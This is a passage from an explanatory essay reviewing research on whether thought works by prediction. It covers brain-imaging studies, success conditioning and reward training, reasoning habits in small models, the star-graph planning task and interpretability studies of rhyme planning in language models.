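A different version of the claim is that people think by producing one word after another. If so, the brain areas that process language should be active when people reason. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with brain scans. In one task, people saw that the list 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule, which could be to copy the last number to the front. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Some of these arguments used invented words, so participants had to rely on logical form.

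The language areas showed little or no extra response when the reasoning got harder. Working out rules engaged the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas active in many kinds of difficult task. Judging arguments engaged areas outside both networks. Two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, scored no better than chance on understanding sentences, but they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems on a standard test of completing visual patterns.

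This evidence comes from only two patients, both of whom had used language for decades before their injuries. Kean and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason. But the patients show that an adult can reason when the brain areas that predict words are badly damaged. This is strong evidence against explaining all human thought by word prediction, but much weaker evidence against prediction in general, because the areas that handle logic could work by predicting something other than words.

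*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the multiple demand network is the controller. In the study, 52 people read sentences and lists of nonsense words in a scanner under six conditions, from pressing a button to answering questions about the content. The language areas responded strongly to sentences in every condition. The multiple demand network responded to sentences and nonsense alike when people had a demanding task.

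However, the division between the language areas and the multiple demand network is only partial. A program could tell sentences from nonsense 69 per cent of the time using activity in the language areas, compared with 56 per cent using activity in the multiple demand network. But when it had to identify which of three tasks someone was doing, it was right 42 per cent of the time using the multiple demand network and 40 per cent using the language areas, where guessing would give 33. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* identifies one group of language impairments after stroke, one group of executive control impairments, and two groups that mix them. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, which pools 561 imaging studies, reports that some areas of the multiple demand network are active when people process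 word meanings.

Activity in a brain area during hard tasks doesn't prove that the area monitors or steers anything. The multiple demand network didn't respond when people judged arguments, which it should have done if it controlled all reasoning.

The closest match between language models and the brain is in the language areas. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that the better a model predicts the next word, the better it predicts these areas' responses to sentences, and that the best models account for nearly all of the response that any model could explain. It adds that the language network "is not the whole mind". So the strongest evidence that brains resemble word predictors comes from areas that seem to contribute little to logic.

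Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between knowing the rules and patterns of a language and using it to get things done. They judged that models had nearly mastered the patterns but were unreliable at using them. Models have improved greatly since then, so that verdict is out of date, but the distinction is still useful. A model that reasons well must have learned more than what the language areas do in people, even if it learned everything from text.

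### Similar output and similar mechanism

Human and model associations would be somewhat similar even if different mechanisms produced them. People who associate beaches with sand write about sandy beaches, and models learn from what they write. A table counting which words appear near each other would also pair "beach" with "sand", but that wouldn't be evidence that the table thinks as people do.

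A similarity between people and models can also disappear on closer inspection. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined a reasoning model's responses to sentences that people find hard to process, such as those that lead the reader to expect the wrong grammar. The model wrote longer chains of thought for these than for simple sentences, much as people take longer to read them. But even for the simple sentences, which people read with little effort, it often wrote about 1,000 tokens and sometimes about 3,000, with much repetition.

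The evidence therefore supports the view that models' output partly resembles people's. Models have learned many of the links that people make, and they move between categories in a similar pattern, but with less variety and fewer changes of direction. There is little evidence that the underlying mechanisms are similar. Researchers would need to show that people and models respond alike when something interferes with the process. For example, they could test whether a model that can state a rule fails to follow it under the same conditions as Duncan's participants.

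## Whether goal pursuit comes from prediction or from reward

A model can share many of people's associations without pursuing any goal. If it pursues goals, it may have learned to do so by predicting what purposeful people write, or from the reward that developers used in later training. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks prediction can't supply a goal. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replies that this isn't a goal because "It doesn't change the world"; the same tokens arrive whatever the model predicts.

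Sutton holds that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He therefore rejects the popular idea that imitating people gives a model a good prior, or starting point, for learning from experience. A prior is an early guess at the truth, so there must be some way to check it, as a weather forecaster can the next day. In Sutton's view, a model talking to a user has no way to check, because nothing in its training defines a right answer.

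Sutton is right that a base model can't influence its training text, but this shows only that accurate prediction isn't a goal in his sense. The model could still take a goal from the text, such as a cook's goal of feeding twelve guests. Once people use the model, its tokens also change the world, for example when a user buys the rice on its shopping list.

Sutton makes an exception for mathematics. When Patel mentions models that won gold at the International Math Olympiad, Sutton grants that they can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks mathematics is like planning because a model can work out the consequences of its assumptions, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence in a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but still argues that agents should learn continuously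 from their own experience.

### Conditioning on success

Probability theory shows how a predictor could come to favour steps that achieve a goal. Suppose a cook has no bread for twelve guests, and the bakeries shut in twenty minutes. In the diaries that a model learned from, 90 per cent of cooks in this position run to the nearest bakery, and only 5 per cent of those find enough bread. The other 10 per cent phone round first, and 80 per cent of those find enough. A model that accurately predicts how such a diary continues gives phoning a probability of 0.1.

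Now suppose that the diary entry has the title "How I saved the dinner". The model should then predict what cooks did on the evenings that ended well. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{step} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(\text{step}) \, p(\text{success} \mid \text{step})}{p(\text{success})}.$$

| Step | Usual probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run to the nearest bakery | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
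| B: phone round first | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.64 |

The two products add up to 0.125, the overall chance of success, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. Nobody has rewarded the model for finding bread, but phoning is now the more probable step because the title is evidence about what the cook did. Any context that reveals a writer's goal and suggests the writer is good at achieving it should have a similar effect.

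However, this imitates successful cooks rather than maximising success. Of every 100 cooks who saved the dinner, 64 phoned first and 36 ran to the nearest bakery and were lucky. A model that chose its own steps with these probabilities would run 36 per cent of the time, although running works only 5 per cent of the time. It would succeed 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 53 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always phoned first.

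Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that conditioning on success never makes a decision-maker worse, and shows how much it helps. For a single choice, let $q$ be the success rate of the chosen step. Then

$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{(\operatorname{mean} q)^2}.$$

For the cook, the right-hand side is 3.24, the relative rise from 12.5 to 53 per cent. The gain is tiny when the options are nearly equal. In Russo's example, someone chooses equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50.5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success raises their success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the possible improvement.

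Developers also use this method in training. They let a model make many attempts, keep the successful ones, and train the model to predict those token by token. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, and the goal affects training only through the choice of text. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) studies what happens when developers repeat the procedure. In the bread example, the probability of phoning would rise from 0.1 to 0.64, then 0.966, then 0.998. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, the success rate approaches the best possible with steps the original model sometimes took. Repeatedly imitating successful attempts therefore comes to maximise success within that limit, but the probability of a step the original model never took stays at zero.

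### Reward with a penalty for straying

Reinforcement learning can reach a similar result directly. In a common version, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The penalty is a number $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a step earns reward $r$, the best solution is

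$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{step}) \propto p(\text{step}) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(\text{step})}{\beta}\right).$$

If the success rates are the rewards and $\beta$ is 0.1, running to the nearest bakery gets a weight of $0.9 \times e^{0.5} \approx 1.48$ and phoning gets $0.1 \times e^{8} \approx 298$. The probability of phoning therefore rises to about 0.995. A model that followed these probabilities would find bread almost 80 per cent of the time.

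The result depends heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, the probability of phoning rises only to 0.19. If it is about 0.27, the probability is 0.64, the same as for conditioning on success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the base model can produce. With no penalty, training encourages a model to put all its probability on the best response. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) warns that this can make the model's responses less varied.

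The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this connection, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to training on human ratings and to training on answers that a program can check. So the formula contains the prior that Sutton said language models couldn't have, and the reward defines what counts as a right answer, which he also found missing.

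In mathematics, developers often reward the whole attempt, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this multiplies the weight of a right attempt relative to a wrong one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ideal result is almost exactly the base model conditioned on success. On a problem that the base model solves one time in eight, the trained model would ideally be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Unlike the cook, the model writes every later step itself, so its success doesn't depend on outside luck that it can't copy.

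For a proof, perfect conditioning and well-rewarded training produce nearly the same results. But a prompt that introduces a correct proof doesn't give the model the proof itself. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* describes how conditioning exactly on a requirement that applies to a whole text can be very hard. Reinforcement learning gets the missing information by having the model attempt proofs and checking whether they are correct.

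### The chess programs

McGoldrick describes two chess programs that get their information from different sources. One predicts grandmasters' moves, and the other chooses moves that win. The second is an idealised program that has explored every possible game, so it can give the chance of winning from any position.

The first program would play better if it predicted only the moves of players who went on to win. It would still copy some of the winners' bad moves, which their opponents failed to punish. The second program would avoid those moves and might find good ones that no grandmaster has played.

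A reasoning model is more like a third program, one that first learned from grandmasters and then played many games of its own, keeping the moves that won. Its early training affects which moves it tries, and therefore which moves reward can strengthen. McGoldrick believes that exploration lets a model learn ideas that never appeared in its training data. We need experiments to tell whether it usually does.

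### Four habits that help a model improve

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small base models given the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. To get 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can use (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

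The researchers looked for four habits in the models' output: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals (breaking a problem into parts), and backward chaining (working back from the target, for instance by looking for a number that divides 75). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

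To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of them written by another model. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the examples contained the habits but all reached wrong answers. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent. So Llama benefited from examples of how to search for an answer, and extra length or correct answers couldn't explain the gain.

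After Llama was trained on examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoals and backward chaining. Qwen at first checked its work by writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it tried one solution after another without comment. Prediction seems to have supplied a set of habits, and reward kept the ones that helped in this game.

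Habits such as verification and backtracking can also come from pretraining text. Gandhi and colleagues found that both were rare even in collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's next-token training on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. Training on similar pages without the habits gave little improvement.

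This is strong evidence that what a model learns from prediction limits what reward can teach it, at least for two small models and one game. It is weaker evidence about controllers, because the researchers identified the habits from the models' wording, and a model can write "let's check" without monitoring anything.

### Knowing how and knowing when

If a base model already has these habits, reinforcement learning may mostly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of base models and reasoning models. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, by their role in the reasoning. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's activations that made it more likely to write such a sentence.

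In the hybrid, the base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers' program edited the base model, using the reasoning model's activations to select the edit. The most capable hybrid that drew on reinforcement learning solved 95.5 per cent of the problems in a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 69.5 per cent for its base model and 97.2 per cent for the reasoning model. Across four such pairs and three sets of problems, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. The program made edits at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

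Choosing the kind of sentence at random reduced the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two pairs tested. Edits in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without edits, so the choice of edit mattered. However, the researchers fitted the edits to the reasoning model's next tokens and also used that model to time them. The edits may have carried some of the reasoning model's knowledge into the base model, so the 76 per cent recovery may not come entirely from ability the base model already had.

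Four other models had learned from reasoning texts written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. For these models, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly organises ones the model already has, though they allow that their edits may have captured the new ways badly. Distillation is itself next-token training, so on this evidence the models that learned by prediction acquired more new ways of reasoning than the models that learned from reward. But they were imitating a reasoning model, so reward had probably shaped the text they learned from.

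*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms the result by a more direct method. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning. Replacing these few tokens was enough to redirect whole solutions, which became nearly twice as long.

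The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word by a fixed rule, after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. Such a rule adds the word whether or not a particular solution needs a second look. In the successful solutions that they examined, three-quarters of the helpful replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than words like "Wait". The trained model had therefore learned more generally what to write next at these positions, which sometimes included a pause to check.

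### An opening that changes what follows

The opening words of an answer can greatly affect whether it is correct. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made the base model Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". This raised the share of problems it solved in a standard mathematics set from 42 to 78 per cent. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75 per cent. That training had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, which appears to explain much of its benefit.

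Starting an answer with "Okay" works because of the text the model was trained on. In a late stage of its next-token training, 83 per cent of the machine-written reasoning texts began with that word. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of these texts and retrained the model. Accuracy on answers starting with "Chicken" rose from 2.4 per cent to 37.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues compare the link between opening with "Chicken" and working carefully to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs. The link is arbitrary, as a conditioned association would be. But the word only starts the process, and the model still has to solve the particular problem.

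The result also resembles the diary entitled "How I saved the dinner". An opening that is common in careful solutions makes a careful continuation more likely, without any change to the model's weights. On the harder competition problems, though, Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright" recovered only 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, so a good opening doesn't replace good decisions later in the solution.

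### Whether reward adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't. A common test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model had failed them when it always chose its most probable token, but it solved each one within 64 random attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model did better with fewer attempts, but after 256 attempts it had solved 61.4 per cent of the problems and the base model 61.6 per cent.

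These comparisons suggest that reward often makes rare successes common, but a model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that picks numbers at random has about a 23 per cent chance of guessing it within 256 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can solve by reasoning.

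There is also evidence that reward builds something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can improve a model's simple steps until it can join them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the chain about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the chain 35 per cent of the time. In practice, a success rate of one in a thousand is hard to distinguish from inability, so the two sides may partly be describing the same change.

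*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features of models' activations that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of training but gained one by the end. Reward may have created new abilities, or the models may have begun to use existing features in a new way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward's effect depends on the problem. Reward mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the model can do. Most of the detailed experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they can't rule out larger effects from the much longer training that leading developers can afford.

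### What follows for prediction as an account of thought

Sutton's objection fails if "account for" means accounting for behaviour. A predictor can favour steps that serve a goal when the context makes success likely, even though it has no reward and accurate prediction isn't a goal in itself. How well it does this depends on how well it can estimate where each step leads. But without reward or other feedback, it can't discover that a step people seldom write down works better than they think.

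These experiments give little support to the claim that human thought works by prediction, since none of them tested people. Sutton argues that infants learn by trying things, such as waving their hands, with no example to copy. He thinks animals have basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but none for imitation. Patel replies with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone every step of hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepts the example but considers such learning a small addition to what people share with other animals. On both views, people learn from consequences as well as from what others do. Prediction would therefore explain only part of human goal pursuit, unless goals are themselves predictions, as active inference holds.

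The evidence partly supports the remaining claim, that training on prediction alone can produce goal-directed thought. Qwen checked its work and backtracked before Gandhi and colleagues trained it with reward, and Olmo matched its reward-trained counterpart with only a different opening. But Olmo had been trained on reasoning texts written by other models. If those models developed their reasoning habits through reward, Olmo learned by prediction what reward had first produced. A cleaner test would check whether a base model trained only on human writing keeps to a goal and corrects its own mistakes without any reinforcement learning.

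## Whether models plan ahead of the word they are writing

Pursuing a goal often means choosing an early step for the sake of a later one. A cook who has decided on a heavy chocolate cake for dessert may therefore put a light fish course before it on the menu. If a language model similarly chooses a word because of one it has not yet written, it is doing more than associating each word with the next. The product formula allows such planning, but training may not produce it.

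### The star graph

In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task on which training fails to produce planning. They blame teacher forcing, the practice of always giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run out from a centre. Each point has a random number. A small example has three arms:

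- 5 → 12 → 40 → 8
- 5 → 31 → 9 → 27
- 5 → 16 → 22 → 3

The model receives all the links in random order, together with the start (5) and the goal (27), and has to write 5, 31, 9, 27. The hard part is choosing 31, because three links leave the centre and only the far end of each arm shows which one is right. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes this single prediction as requiring look-ahead along the whole arm. An easy way to find 31 is to start at 27 and follow the links back to the centre.

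Teacher forcing gives the model an even easier way to predict everything except 31. When it has to predict 9, its input already contains the correct 31, so it can find the link that starts at 31 and copy the number at the other end. It can then predict 27 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

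Once the model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more about the route from the later tokens. Only its errors on the first choice can then help it learn to trace the arm backwards, and getting some of the backward steps right doesn't reduce those errors. Suppose each of four steps has 10 candidate operations. A learner would need at most 40 trials to find the right ones with feedback on each step, but might have to try all 10,000 combinations with feedback only on the final result.

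Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on 200,000 graphs each. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is 20 per cent of the time with five arms. To check for the trick, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step. On most graphs, the models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

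Two changes to the training helped. The first replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless filler token, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, and GPT-2 learned the later points on the path before the earlier ones. The second had the models write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the task.

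Later work has confirmed the original failure but found more ways to avoid it. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a left-to-right model still guessed at random among five arms, while diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right, were almost perfectly accurate. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to the learning process, since a transformer can learn the solution when it is trained to predict several tokens at once. But Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that models can learn the task even with teacher forcing if the setting changes, and traced part of the difficulty to how the examples represent the graph. Training a model on the same graph with several goals helped, presumably because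 only the goal can then explain why the first step differs.

A different training objective can also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes small models that learned to predict both the next token and the order in which later tokens would appear. On the largest graphs tested, which had five arms, only this method reached perfect accuracy, and training to predict several future tokens failed. The supply of training examples matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), two earlier methods did worse with a fixed set of 200,000 graphs than they had in studies that generated new graphs throughout training.

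The star graph shows that training on next tokens doesn't always produce an accurate next-token predictor, even when an easy solution exists. It is weaker evidence about language models in general. The models that wrote the path backwards also learned by teacher forcing, so changing the order of the answer was enough to remove the problem. A reasoning model could trace the path backwards in its chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning may also help. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that planning is more useful to a model when it trains on its own attempts, because a bad early choice then spoils what follows, whereas teacher forcing replaces that choice with the correct token.

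### A rhyme before the line begins

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written whatever made sense and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

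The researchers used an additional network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features had led to "rabbit". Many of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

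Activation edits confirmed that these features affected the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same kind of edit had no effect at other points in the text. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" changed the model's next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

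Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so the edit that changed one to the other can't have worked just by altering the model's record of how the first line ended. The model probably found both candidates by association, through the sound they share with "grab it". But a chain in which each word prompts the next can't explain why a word at the end of the line affected the words before it. Lashley drew a similar conclusion about human speech.

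The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, which nobody outside Anthropic can examine in the same way.

### The same test on open models

Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a simpler kind of edit. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with each ending and took the difference:

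$$v = 1.5 \, (\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}}).$$

They then added $v$ to the activations at one token at the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ended with "a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the edit and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it.

They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which this representation shapes the words in between. To measure forward planning, they counted how often the edit produced the new rhyme. It did so about as often as the models normally rhymed correctly, except in two of the weakest base models. To measure backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the line had been leading up to a rhyme in "-ight",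 the model should often choose such a word even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models did this more often than chance.

The second measure could reflect subject matter rather than planning. First lines that end in "night" or "light" may lead to second lines about stars, and a line about stars may end in "night" even if the model didn't plan it. Lines written after an edit led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one, which helps address this concern. But an edit made from the average of many "-ight" lines might also carry some of their subject matter.

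Questions gave cleaner evidence of planning, but over a shorter distance. "What large mammal is endangered?" could have the answer "an elephant" or "a whale". Maar and colleagues edited the activations at the question mark to favour one noun over the other, and all 23 models changed their choice of "a" or "an" to match before writing the noun. Larger models and those post-trained to follow instructions generally showed stronger signs of planning, but base models showed them too, so training on next tokens is apparently enough to produce planning over at least a few words.

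### Where the plan is

For most of these models, the rhyme edit worked only at the last word of the first line, which makes the result harder to interpret. Changing the activations at "wing" may just make the model proceed as if the line had ended with "night", and a model that improvised its rhymes would then rhyme with "night" too.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family, it was fairly accurate at the line break. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that rhymed differently. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time (margin of error 48 to 78). In the largest Qwen and Llama models it had almost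 no effect, although replacing the activations at the rhyme word worked well.

So the Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it from there. They took it directly from the rhyme word instead. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that most of this information reached the line break through five attention heads, the small components that carry information from one token to another.

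Going back to the rhyme word doesn't rule out planning, because a model could plan by checking the word repeatedly instead of storing it. The test is whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it, and the evidence on this conflicts. Hanna and Ameisen edited the rhyme features of Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The edit also changed the middle of the second line. But when they removed the last word and kept the edit in place, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the changed line than from the original, so the changes apparently hadn't prepared for it.

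The disagreement with Maar and colleagues may be mostly about how far ahead models plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 usually begins the second line of a couplet with little planning and retrieves the rhyme near the end. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active early enough to set up a phrase like "in the night". Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme in Gemma2 9B mostly affected words towards the end of the line. Many open models may therefore plan the last phrase but not the whole line.

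### Planning or useful leftovers

Later words may be detectable in a model's activations even if the model isn't planning ahead, because computations that help with the next token can happen to be useful later as well. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call these computations breadcrumbs. They distinguish them from pre-caching, in which a model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help later.

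Wu and colleagues tested the difference by changing how models learn. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on the token that a model predicts at position $i$. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at that position to reduce

$$\ell_i + \ell_{i+1} + \cdots + \ell_T,$$

because later predictions can draw on what the model computed earlier. Their "myopic" training uses only $\ell_i$, so the model gets no credit for preparing anything. If it still predicts nearly as well, breadcrumbs are enough.

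Ordinary training succeeded on an artificial task that required preparation, while myopic training failed almost completely. The difference was small on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model had an average loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the latest token had a loss of 5.33. So the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, though the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

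*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger effect in very small models trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised their loss from 2.53 to 3.29. These models could learn simple grammar without pre-caching but needed pre-caching to predict the stories well. In Gemma 2, however, the features that best predicted tokens a few places ahead tended to be those that mattered most for the next token. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

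They also describe another way such features can arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns because it is useful at one position also runs at positions where it isn't useful. This could explain Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the features Qwen-3 uses to plan for "accountant" seem to represent the word in general, not just during planning. The model may have learned them for predicting "accountant" as the very next word, and then come to use them earlier in the text.

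But a feature's origin doesn't settle whether it now serves as a plan. Pre-caching isn't always planning, because a model can prepare a number for later without the number affecting any word in between. Breadcrumbs can also be part of a plan. If the model is going to write "rabbit", then "like" is a good next word, so the "rabbit" feature helps with the next token precisely because it is a plan. A feature's usefulness for the next token is therefore not evidence against planning.

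Reading a later word from a model's activations is also not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although writing this sequence requires no planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models' activations carried information about tokens further ahead in path-finding than in tasks based on simple grammars. This suggests that models look further ahead when a task demands it, but doesn't show that the information affects their choices.

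Researchers can distinguish planning from information that just happens to help with later words by editing a model's representation of a later word and checking whether the words before it change to fit. Hanna and Ameisen did this with "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Smaller Qwen-3 models almost always wrote "a", the more common article, and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had wrongly written "a" made "an" much more likely.

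Hanna and Ameisen answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word by pointing to similar planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the choice between "is" and "are" but hardly forms one word with it. A stronger test would use a longer gap before the planned word and two candidates for that word that fit the earlier text equally well, as "rabbit" and "habit" did. It would also keep the final word as planned while blocking the plan's influence on the words in between. If the line then no longer led naturally to its ending, the plan had been shaping those words to fit it.

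### From one line to an hour

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, whereas a model that wrote 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 in an hour. Pursuing a goal for an hour also differs in kind from finishing a couplet. A couplet's form determines where the rhyme goes and how it should sound, and many words will usually fit. Someone cooking for twelve people has to put many tasks in order, and some of them matter only because of others. They need to buy the rice before they can cook it, and to leave in time to reach the shop before it shuts.

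A model could write its plan down and reread it, as a cook uses a list, instead of keeping it in its activations for an hour. It would then only have to plan the next few words based on what it had written. So the short range of planning in these experiments doesn't limit how long a model can pursue a goal. But a written plan helps only if the model keeps using it and changes it when something goes wrong. A cook who finds the shop shut has to realize that rice is no longer an option and choose something else. None of the rhyme experiments required a model to give up a failed plan.

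## Whether models notice errors and return to the goal

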